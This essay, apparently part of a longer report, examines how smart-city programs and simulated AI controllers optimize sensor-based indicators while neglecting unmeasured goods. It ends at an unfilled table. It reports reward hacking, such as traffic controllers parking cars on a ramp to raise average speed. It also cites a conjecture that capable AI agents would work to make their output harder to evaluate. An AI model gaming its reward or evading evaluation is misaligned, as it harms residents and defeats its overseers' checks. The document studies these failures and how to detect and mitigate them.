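# What smart-city programs show about AI that optimizes what sensors measure

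## How sensor data come to steer a city service

A smart city runs some of its public services on data from sensors, cameras and digital records. Traffic lights adjust to the measured flow of cars, police departments send patrols where software forecasts crime, and environmental agencies act on readings from air monitors. Sometimes an artificial intelligence (AI) system chooses the action, but often an official still does, using the same numbers. In both cases, somebody has chosen which numbers count as success, and those numbers cover only part of what residents want from the service. It is an open question whether the other things residents want get worse while the numbers improve, and how anyone would find out.

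### From detector to street

At an intersection with traffic lights, detectors register vehicles, a button on a pole registers pedestrians who press it, and a computer in a roadside cabinet, the signal controller, switches the lights. Digital controllers have recorded these events since the 1970s, but engineers began to analyze the records only in the early 2000s, according to the literature review in the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has since promoted this analysis. FHWA's *A Methodology and Case Study* describes a digital log of events inside the controller, such as a light turning from green to yellow, each time-stamped to the tenth of a second. The standard list of event types had 45 codes in 2008 and 117 by 2019. Such a log is telemetry, a continuous stream of measurements from devices or records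 to whoever runs a service.

The log omits anyone who doesn't set off a detector. This includes pedestrians who cross without pressing the button and those who see six lanes of traffic and turn back. Some agencies supplement or replace detector data with location data from phones and connected cars, which require no equipment in the road. These data cover only the vehicles that transmit, and the National Academies note that they don't directly show people on foot or on bicycles. Somebody with neither a car nor a phone can therefore be absent from both sources. Button presses can partly fill the gap. Researchers have found that presses correlate strongly with observed pedestrian counts, and a team in Utah used a year of presses at 90 intersections to estimate how many people walk there, with low error.

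Software then turns the log into a few numbers. Utah's transportation department maintains an open-source package that does this, and other agencies have built on it. The package estimates the delay on an approach as the time between the last moment a detector switches on during red and the first moment one switches off during green. If the last car to arrive on red rolls onto the detector at 8:00:10, and the first car rolls off after the light changes at 8:00:42, the estimate is 32 seconds. An indicator is the number that someone computes from telemetry and uses to steer the service; average vehicle delay is a common one. The delay estimate for pedestrians is cruder. It is the time from the first press of the button to the walk signal, which overstates the wait of people who arrive later and leaves out anyone who never pressed.

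Most of the available indicators concern cars. The Academies' tables list 41 measures of mobility, nearly all about vehicles, compared with six of safety and five of walking or cycling. The Utah package omits the two safety measures that come closest to capturing near misses, one based on how soon two road users would have collided and the other on the crash risk in each signal cycle. No entry in the tables covers noise or whether a crossing feels comfortable.

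An agency with hundreds of intersections wants even fewer numbers. One scheme in the Academies' review takes a weighted average of four measures: the share of cars that arrive on green, that share relative to the length of the green, the greens too short to clear their queues, and the cars that enter on red. None of the four covers pedestrians. Another scheme grades a corridor in several areas, including safety, and gives the whole corridor its lowest grade. Smoother traffic can make up for more red-light running in the first scheme but not in the second.

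The optimizer is the official, agency or AI system that then acts on the numbers to improve the indicator. Pennsylvania's transportation department did this by hand when it used a chart of green lights that failed to clear their queues to argue for starting one timing plan before 7:15 in the morning. In adaptive signal control, software adjusts the timing itself as measured traffic changes. The Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System uses the ratio of traffic demand to the capacity of the green phase. A newer system uses machine learning to predict a bus's arrival up to two minutes ahead, so that the signals can give it priority. The choice of measure depends on priorities that somebody set earlier. According to a National Academies guide to signal management, an agency concerned with vehicle throughput on a main road may emphasize measures of smooth progression, while one that puts pedestrians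 first on a local street may measure their delay.

The last step is a change on the street. Suppose the agency lengthens the green on the main road at night. More cars arrive on green and average delay falls, but people who want to cross wait longer and traffic passes bedroom windows faster. The intended outcome is what the service is for, here safe and quick travel for everyone, and the indicator covers only part of it. An unmeasured good is something residents value that the indicator leaves out entirely, such as quiet, or an easy crossing for someone with a walker. The evidence for some other possible losses is weaker. The Academies write that long waits may go with more crossing against the light, but that field observation has not confirmed this. Studies of whether less delay goes with fewer or milder crashes have mixed results.

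### Two laws about indicators

Economists and social scientists met this problem long before cities had so much data. Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any regular pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He had watched the relationships behind monetary policy break down, most severely for the quantities central banks had picked as targets. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the remark was a humorous, throwaway line.

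Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell stated the law in a 1976 paper on program evaluation, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He took the supporting evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

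Under Goodhart's law, a measure's correlation with a goal can weaken once someone optimizes the measure. Short vehicle delays, for example, may have gone along with good streets until someone began to minimize delay. Campbell's law adds people whose careers depend on the measure. One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, officers failed to record complaints or held them back until they had solved the case. Burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to additional burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. Traffic-signal software involves no such career pressure, but a program that searches for the timing with the least vehicle delay can still neglect pedestrians by giving them less time to cross, and formal models of such neglect do not require dishonesty.

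Campbell remarks that the missing complaints are hard to check because no independent record of them exists. An independent measure is a second measurement that can check the indicator and that nobody uses to judge the optimizer. A household survey about burglaries could check the clearance rate, and an observer at the crosswalk or a noise meter on a balcony could check the indicator used at the intersection.

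Comfort and welcome are harder to check this way, because people can also dispute what a second measurement of them should measure. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) asked small groups of Montréal residents to rate photographs of streets, and found that they agreed more about some visible qualities than about how inclusive a street was. Discussion narrowed the disagreement on some criteria but did not remove it. Mushkani then trained a model to extend the residents' ratings to about 45,000 street images, and concluded that relying on pictures alone limits what a city can govern on this basis.

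### How far cities check

The term "smart city" has had a broad meaning since about 2010. *Towards evaluation design for smart city development* (Caird and Hallett, 2018) applies it to new towns, such as Songdo in South Korea, and to older cities that added the technology later, such as Barcelona. The paper cites a British standard under which a smart city should integrate physical, digital and human systems. South Korea's official plans shifted over the years from networks and cameras toward citizen participation.

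Evaluation has not kept up with what smart-city programs promise. Caird and Hallett studied Birmingham, Bristol, Manchester, Milton Keynes and Peterborough in 2015. The five cities evaluated individual projects, mainly because funders required it, and had not made evaluation part of their ordinary management and reporting. Milton Keynes could not measure effects on the whole city because most of its projects did not operate at that scale. Peterborough's funders cared more about demonstrations that bigger cities could copy than about the program's impact. Officials were also reluctant to evaluate more, because Bristol already reported about 150 indicators a year and those in Manchester worried that early evaluation would end good ideas. Project results are also hard to combine into city-wide results. CITYkeys, a European effort to standardize smart-city indicators, could not quantitatively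 link most of its project-level indicators to city-level ones.

That fieldwork is more than ten years old, but later European evidence looks similar. Under the EU's Lighthouse program, 134 cities tested more than 550 smart-city solutions between 2014 and 2025. The European Commission's *Advancing Smart City solutions across Europe* assesses the results, focusing particularly on upscaling and replication, which do not show whether residents are better off. The European Court of Auditors (2023) credited the program with tangible solutions but warned that poor coordination might limit their wider adoption. The court's *Urban pollution in the EU* (2025) examined 13 EU-funded projects in Athens, Barcelona and Kraków. The auditors often could not tell whether a project had worked, because it had no indicators for its contribution to cleaner air or less noise.

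In *What is the impact of smart city development?*, Lim, Edelenbos and Gianoli (2023) compared 160 South Korean cities around 2008 and again around 2018, using 17 indicators taken mostly from existing national statistics. Eleven of the cities had comprehensive smart-city programs, 41 had programs limited to transport and security, and 108 had none. The indicators include residents' views of government transparency and information security, which few project evaluations would have had reason to collect.

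### Harm that somebody has to measure

If an optimizer harms a good that it doesn't measure, the harm can be detected only if someone else measures that good. An evaluation can therefore have three outcomes, which readers often confuse: the good declined, it did not change, or nobody measured it.

In the eleven Korean cities with comprehensive smart-city programs, the overall score rose from 56.1 to 58.2 over a decade, but the score for information security, as residents perceived it, fell from 30.4 to 14.9. In cities without programs, the security score rose from 47.0 to 57.8. A difference-in-differences comparison, which assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed alike, subtracts the second change from the first and gives −26.3 points (−15.5 minus 10.8). Perceived government transparency also fell in the eleven cities, from 79.8 to 55.1, and the overall score alone would not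 reveal either decline. However, the scores are percentiles, so they show that these cities fell relative to other Korean cities, not how much trust they lost in absolute terms. The transparency data exist only by province. The eleven cities were also richer from the start, and something other than sensors may have changed opinion there.

A study can show that nothing changed only if its measurements are precise enough to detect a change. Lim and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on online participation in the 41 cities with limited programs, where it changed by only 1.8 points relative to cities without programs. But satisfaction with life rose 20.5 points in the eleven cities and fell 1.8 points in cities without programs, and that difference was not significant either. With only eleven cities, even a large effect could fail to reach statistical significance.

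European noise policy shows what happens when too few people, or none, monitor a problem. EU law sets binding limits for air pollutants and requires governments to monitor them. For noise, it requires maps and action plans but sets no limits or reduction targets. The auditors found that air quality was improving, although Athens, Barcelona and Kraków had met the standards only recently or not always. They could say little about progress on noise because most member states had left gaps in their assessments or reported late. The Commission estimates EU spending on clean air at about €185.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 but has no such estimate for noise.

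*Urban pollution in the EU* cites an estimate that long-term noise contributes to 12,000 premature deaths in Europe every year. The evidence does not show whether noise got better or worse as cities worked to clean their air. Governments, not AI systems, made the choices about air and noise, but an AI controller that used the same monitors would have the same gap in its noise data.

### What each kind of study can show

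The conclusions a study can support also depend on what the researchers compared their measurements with. A randomized trial, in which chance decides which streets or districts get a program, can show that the program caused a difference. A natural experiment, in which a rule or an accident decides, can show the same if the places with and without the program were otherwise alike. A before-and-after comparison can show that an outcome changed, but not that the program changed it, since traffic, crime and weather change anyway. A simulation can show what a controller does in a model where the researcher can count everything of value, but not whether a real street would behave that way. A survey can show what residents notice, believe and object to, and may be the only way to measure trust or comfort. Even a flawless trial of signal timing cannot show how pedestrians are affected if the researchers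 record only vehicle delay.

Campbell wanted far more random assignment, though he admitted that dropouts can weaken it. In the New Jersey experiment with a negative income tax, 25.3 percent of the control group dropped out over three years, compared with 6.5 percent of the group that received the most generous payments. Campbell thought such gaps were large enough to create false effects. He still thought these biases were smaller than those of casually chosen comparison groups, and much easier to estimate.

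## Why an optimizer neglects what it cannot measure

The basic explanation comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both can be right, because a reward affects how hard people work and which tasks they work on.

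### Two tasks, one measured

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to give each task and bears a personal burden that depends on the effort given to all of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on whatever it can measure. Suppose a city pays its signal engineers a bonus for reducing vehicle delay but nothing for making crossings easier, because nobody measures that. The bonus's effect on crossings depends on how the two tasks interact. They are substitutes when more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, as when both have to fit into the same working day. A bigger bonus for reducing delay then causes effort shifting, a move of work or resources from unmeasured goods to measured ones. The tasks are complements when effort on one makes effort on the other easier. An engineer who has to visit an intersection to retime it for cars can check the crossing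 on the same trip, so the bonus may improve crossings too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the best commission for such a case. If the measure contains no error, it is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much one more unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much one more unit on the unmeasured task raises that task's own marginal cost. If each task is worth $100 a unit, the best commission is $50 when the tasks are substitutes and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, and $150 when they are complements and the ratio is −0.5. So even with a perfect vehicle detector, the best commission for engineers would be less than the full value of shorter delays when that work competes with work on crossings.

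By the same reasoning, the best commission can be zero. Commercial construction contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time, but home remodeling contracts seldom do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that homeowners can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, whereas commercial work is more standardized and its buyers can specify and check quality. If a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract in their model pays a fixed sum. That result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide that effort among tasks as the homeowner asks. A signal program, by contrast, gives no weight to pedestrians unless its designers include them in its objective.

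### Neglect can still leave residents better off

Suppose the value of a street to residents is √a + √b, where a is the effort spent on a measured good, such as short vehicle delays, and b is the effort spent on an unmeasured one, such as easy crossings. With square roots, each additional unit of effort on a good adds less value than the one before. If an agency splits ten units of effort evenly, total value is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If it puts all ten into the measured good, the indicator, √a, rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but total value falls to 3.16 because crossings contribute nothing.

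But perhaps the agency would exert only four units of effort if nobody measured its work. Split evenly, they produce √2 + √2 = 2.83. Measurement then leaves residents better off, even though it makes the agency neglect crossings completely. Measurement helps residents if the agency would otherwise have exerted fewer than five units, split evenly, and harms them if it would have exerted more. A decline in an unmeasured good therefore isn't enough to tell whether a program was worthwhile.

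Neglect can also be partial. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the multitask model to AI agents. It uses λ, a number between 0 and 1, for how far the evaluation, rather than everything the designer wants, drives the agent's behavior. In the simplest version, the measured good keeps its full weight and the unmeasured one has a weight of 1 − λ. The table applies these weights to the ten units, with the two extremes added.

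| λ | Effort on measured good | Effort on unmeasured good | Indicator | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Residents lose 0.47 from moving the first four units and 0.84 from moving the last one. At least in this example, an optimizer that gives a little weight to the unmeasured good avoids most of the loss.

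The loss also shrinks when work on the measured good helps the unmeasured one. Signal timing that lets cars pass without stopping, for example, may spare neighbors the noise of engines pulling away. If each unit of work on the measured good also counted as a tenth of a unit on the other, putting everything into the measured good would give a value of 4.16, compared with 4.59 for the best split. If it counted as half a unit, putting everything into the measured good would be the best split, with a value of 5.40. Wang and Huang discuss such spillovers only briefly. They expect spillovers to reduce neglect but not end it, because some unmeasured goods won't fully track any measured one.

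### An AI with an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system, which it calls a robot, acting for a person who cares about several attributes of the world. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but a shared constraint limits how much of them all the world can hold at once. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the robot improves that objective step by step until it can do no better. It gets no benefit from preserving the omitted attributes, though it does not aim to reduce them.

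Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a measured one, so the process would not yet have settled.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may or may not be a disaster, depending on how bad the minimum is. In the worked example the minimum is zero effort on crossings, and residents could still be better off than before. The second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's total utility below any given level. Loosely, moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do great damage.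 Diminishing returns help to meet the first condition, since each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less while the sacrifice needed to achieve it does more harm.

Outcomes can improve before this happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the objective, so choosing the two measures better would only postpone the decline.

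### How well a city fits the theorem

The shared constraint fits a traffic light closely. In a 90-second cycle, each second of green added for the main road is a second less for people waiting to cross it. This remains true when software replaces engineers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the scarce resource is the worker's attention. A computer may have plenty of attention, but it can't lengthen the cycle without making somebody wait longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. That remedy is less useful here, because if a city gave vehicle flow and crossings to separate teams, they would still share the same cycle.

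Other assumptions fit less well. A signal plan that nobody has revised for years may waste green time on empty approaches, so new software can help both drivers and pedestrians until that waste is gone. The model also assumes that giving up some of one attribute always allows more of another, which is false when the goods are complements. Real services also have minimum standards. If engineers program a minimum crossing time into the controller, the optimizer cannot go below it, but EU law sets no such minimum for quiet.

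The robot in the theorem also optimizes endlessly toward a fixed objective. Officials have other duties and get complaints, and many signal programs can adjust the timing only within set bounds. The model also has only one person with one set of preferences, and the paper leaves combining many people's preferences to future work. A longer green light may help everyone on a bus and hurt someone who crosses with a walker, so a claim that a change makes things worse has to specify for whom. The theorem is most relevant to software that can freely reassign a fixed resource, with few guaranteed minimums, to improve an indicator that nobody revisits. Even then, it predicts the direction of a loss much better than its size.

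One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to limit the robot's impact by making it hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. A city could do it only for the goods it has thought of, for example by requiring that new signal timing never lengthen pedestrians' average wait at a crossing. The city would have to measure that wait, but it wouldn't have to decide how many seconds of drivers' time a second of pedestrians' time is worth.

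The other remedy is to update the objective. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world, then gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing better than switching the robot off immediately, which yields no gain, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny measured improvement. The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world only slowly between reviews. At each review, the person can then choose the attributes where a given amount of resources would do the most good. A city might start with vehicle and bus delay, then replace one of them once long waits at crossings had become the more serious problem. In the model, the two remedies together lead to the best attainable state. But the reviewer must be able to see all the attributes, including those outside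 the objective, which in a city requires independent measures.

### Four ways an indicator can fail

An indicator can also mislead about the thing it is meant to represent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. They often occur together and matter more as optimization gets more powerful.

Regressional failure comes from chance. Suppose a city tries fifty timing plans for a week each and keeps the one with the least recorded delay. The winner is probably a good plan that also had a quiet week. If luck varies as much as the plans' true quality, and both are normally distributed, about half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average plan will disappear later. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest failure to beat, because a statistician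 can discount extreme scores in advance.

The discount works less well when errors are occasionally enormous. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the problem. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true gains, a higher score among the top scores goes with a worse result. A broken vehicle detector may record no cars and therefore no delay. Software that searches a whole city for the shortest delay could then copy the timing from intersections with broken detectors.

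Extremal failure occurs when optimization leads outside the conditions in which people observed the indicator. If a city's ordinary timing plans all give pedestrians a similar share of the cycle, the plans with less vehicle delay may also mean less waiting for everyone. But a program that searches every possible plan may find one that reduces vehicle delay by giving pedestrians almost no time. The measurement can also break down at an extreme. Once a queue on a side street extends past the detector, additional cars may no longer add to the recorded delay, so a controller can do well on the indicator by letting the queue grow.

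In causal failure, improving the indicator breaks its link to the goal. Suppose a city wants more people to walk, and estimates how many do by counting presses of crossing buttons. Signs urging pedestrians to press the button would raise the count without getting more people to walk. This can happen even when everyone understands the original relationship, because the intervention changes it.

Adversarial failure requires someone with other goals, such as the police officers in Campbell's example who held back complaints. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that a British reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a city pays a contractor for each streetlight repair, the contractor could install bulbs that soon fail. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable AI agent would start to spend effort on making its work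 harder to evaluate, and that extra capability could then leave its owner worse off. They have only a partial analysis, not a proof.

When an indicator omits a good, the goal has several causes, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and the indicator reflects only some of them. According to the classification in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), designers of AI controllers can also give the right goods the wrong weights, use a poor proxy for a concept, or measure too small an area. Another error is to reward an intermediate goal as if it were the final one. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate goal can make an agent stay there permanently, because reaching the final goal, despite its far larger reward, commits the agent to a long period with little reward afterward. The share of cars that arrive on a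 green light is likewise only a means to quick and safe travel.

### Cheap action and costly checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that AI makes these problems more pressing. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In their model, the cost of automation is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling computing power halves it. The cost of verification is an expert's wage times the time until the truth about the result emerges, divided by the expert's experience. More computing power doesn't directly reduce this cost. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, they expect AI agents to satisfy measurable stand-ins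 and neglect what people wanted but did not measure.

Detectors can show the effect of a new signal plan on vehicle delay within a day, but at an intersection with one or two serious crashes a year, it may take many years of data to show an effect on safety. Checks also differ in how much work they take. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones require increasingly laborious steps, such as independent recalculation or consulting a specialist. An official can look at a dashboard in a few minutes, but sending observers to every crossing takes far more staff time.

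Wang and Huang add that evaluation may fall behind as AI agents get more tools, because the tools interact. If every pair can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality to check and 20 create at least 210. A city agent that controlled signals, bus priority and parking prices together would face a small version of this problem. Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score can't solve it because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. That goes too far. In their own model, a single score that weighted every good as residents do would cause no neglect, so the difficulty is getting every good into the score.

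In machine-learning contests, the optimizers are people helped by AI. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contestants who divide their effort between creative work, which the organizer values, and mechanical work that raises the score. AI has made the mechanical work easy, and contestants do too much of it.

The claim that verification is getting scarcer has a weakness. Catalini and colleagues classify a check as execution as soon as somebody can reduce it to a measurement, so what remains as verification is hard to automate partly by definition. If cameras begin to count waiting pedestrians reliably, the city can check more than before, even though that check would now be classified as execution. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend tools that make AI agents' behavior easier to inspect, though they warn that an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the system it audits.

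*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that can buy verification to weaken an AI agent's pursuit of a flawed score. One unit of verification reduces that pursuit to 37 percent of its original strength, and two units reduce it to 14 percent. The firms' owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, although shifting a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification would still raise welfare. City departments may have weaker reasons to buy it than these owners do. A firm suffers when its software doesn't do what the firm needs, whereas pedestrians bear most of the harm from a bad crossing and the department pays for the observers.

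### Predictions for the evidence

The models were built for workers, firms and idealized robots, but they make four predictions that studies of city services can test.

- The indicator improves. Part of the improvement may be luck or manipulation, so an independent measure of the same good should usually show a smaller gain. If the indicator doesn't move at all, the program has probably not optimized much, and its effect on other goods is a poor test of the theory.
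- Unmeasured goods that compete with the indicator for the same time, space, money or staff get worse. This may take a while if the old system was wasteful, and it should stop wherever a rule sets a floor.
- Unmeasured goods that benefit from the same work do not get worse, and may improve. If they decline as much as the competing goods do, something other than effort shifting is probably responsible.
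- Stronger optimization widens the gap between the indicator and the competing goods. Larger bonuses, more powerful software or more freedom to change the service should all have this effect, so a study that compares several strengths is more informative than one that compares a program only with its absence.

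## Simulated AI controllers given an incomplete goal

Simulated AI controllers often use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn the most over time. Designers do not tell the software how to earn the reward, so it may find ways they never considered. Researchers call a reward that only stands in for the goal a proxy reward, which corresponds to a city's indicator. They call their own formula for the intended outcome the true reward, and in a simulation they can compute both for every run.

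### Fast highways and early lockdowns

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained controllers on nine flawed proxy rewards, six of them in simulations of traffic or an epidemic. In one traffic task, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the controller sets the acceleration of a few autonomous ones. The true reward favors short commutes and smooth driving, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic a little. Those with larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp and left them there.

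Average speed can be higher when a car parks on the ramp than when it merges. Suppose a merging car slows 19 highway cars from 30 meters per second to 25, and then travels at 25 itself. The average speed of the 20 cars is 25. If the car parks on the ramp instead, the average is 28.5, even though that car never arrives.

The epidemic task simulates COVID-19 in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Each day the controller sees test results and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, which has five settings. The true reward covers public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but one of the proxies leaves out the political cost. With that proxy, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was good for health and the economy but did badly on political cost, because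 the controller imposed strict rules while hospitals showed little sign of an outbreak. Pan and colleagues expect that to cause unrest. Whether this policy is a failure depends on how much political cost matters, and the researchers chose that weight.

In a simulation of insulin treatment, Pan and colleagues used a diabetic patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a similar set-up but made cost the proxy and health the goal. In both versions, the outcome left out of the proxy got worse.

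### Whether stronger optimizers do more damage

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As size increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, all in the traffic and epidemic simulations, it fell suddenly at some threshold size, when the controller switched to a different strategy. A city that upgraded its software in small steps might therefore see several harmless upgrades before a harmful one. The true reward did not fall for the other four proxies, including one that gave too little weight to health in the epidemic simulation and one that gave too little to smooth driving.

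The evidence on training time is more limited, because Pan and colleagues varied it only in an Atari video game. Longer training helped the true goal at first and then harmed it. They also found that more precise control of the cars and more testing for the virus each left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward, though more testing lowered it only slightly. In these experiments, better measurement did not make up for an incomplete goal.

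More recent evidence from AI coding suggests the opposite about model size. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and some visible tests, then scored their programs on hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, though none of the strongest closed it completely. One possible explanation is that a coding agent can read what its user wants, while the highway controller receives only a number. If so, greater capability improves results when the optimizer has information about the intended outcome, but worsens them when it has only the indicator.

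Detecting the problem afterward is also hard. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a new controller's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a harmful controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector for the epidemic task scored 88 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

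### Staying close to ordinary behavior

Parking on the ramp is an example of extremal failure. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of doing the job, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. But human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation need not hold for a controller that does.

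Their remedy is to penalize the controller for ending up in situations that are rare under the base policy. It maximizes

proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, r is the correlation, and χ² measures how far the controller's mix of situations departs from the usual one. Suppose cars normally spend 1 percent of the time standing on the ramp. If the controller raises this to 2 percent, √χ² is 0.10, and if it raises it to 50 percent, √χ² is 4.9. With a correlation of 0.6, the penalties are 0.08σ and 3.9σ. The controller can still make small adjustments, but parking on the ramp pays only if it increases the proxy enormously.

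In the traffic simulation, where scores are negative because they count costs, human-like driving scored −2.28 (in thousands) on the true reward. The controller that optimized average speed without a penalty scored −57.38. The best penalty raised the score to −1.15, and a controller trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93, so the penalty achieved 84 percent of the improvement over human-like driving that direct training did. In the epidemic simulation, the corresponding scores were −12.26, −29.57, −10.24 and −2.65, and the penalty achieved only 21 percent of the improvement. This is probably because staying near past policies prevents the worst outcomes but doesn't train the controller to reduce a political cost that its reward omits.

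Even these figures are somewhat flattering, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a city that could compute the true reward would not need a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They instead train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst true reward still consistent with the assumed correlation. In the same simulations, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method. One version assumes that the designer can list every relevant feature and is unsure only about the weights. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list, as is usually the case with an unmeasured good.

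### Correcting the goal by comparison

Another approach is to show somebody two outcomes and ask which is better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with the flawed proxies in the traffic and epidemic simulations. Its method compares a run by the current controller with a run by a reference policy. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for what happened in the worse run. It then trains a new controller and repeats the comparison. This matched or beat the alternatives tested. However, the comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward, not from a person, so they already took account of political cost and the cars on the ramp, which real officials would first have to notice.

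Describing the goal in words may not be enough either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 to write reward functions for tasks that included highway driving and pandemic restrictions. Even when Gemini was given an extremely detailed description of the goal, its reward function often ranked simulated runs no better than one written without that description. Learning the reward function from comparisons of imagined outcomes worked better. One such comparison was between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules.

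### Signals that count people on foot

The most direct fix is to add what the reward omits, but designers of traffic-signal controllers have rarely done this for pedestrians. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies that used reinforcement learning to control several intersections at once and found only two that included pedestrians in the reward. The reward for their own controller penalizes the number of delayed travelers, whether they are walking, driving or riding a tram. In simulations of seven Melbourne traffic scenarios, the controller delayed fewer people than the methods they compared it with.

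In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one controller for eight signals along a 750-meter road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. One signal is at an intersection and the other seven are at crosswalks between intersections. For each group, the reward multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait, scales the result, and applies an exponential penalty. If five pedestrians are waiting at one crosswalk and nobody is waiting at the others, doubling the longest wait from 4 to 8 seconds raises the penalty from about 7 to 55. The controller therefore can't easily shorten the average wait by making a few people wait very long.

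The pedestrian data came from campus Wi-Fi logs from September 2021, which recorded when phones and laptops connected in 82 buildings. Poudel and colleagues turned these records into 2,223 walking trips an hour. They removed devices that seemed to stay in one place, to avoid counting their owners twice, and people who appeared on fewer than three days a month. The logs show which buildings people visited, but not where they crossed the road or how long they waited. Visitors and people without a connected device are missing. The vehicle data came from only 21 minutes of video, which gave 202 vehicles an hour.

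Poudel and colleagues report waits up to 52 percent shorter per vehicle and 67 percent shorter per pedestrian than under fixed signal timing. But the real road has no signals at the seven crosswalks, where drivers must yield to pedestrians. The table gives average waits in seconds, including those from a simulation of the crosswalks without signals.

| Traveler and demand | Fixed timing | No signals at crosswalks | Learned control |
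|---|---|---|---|
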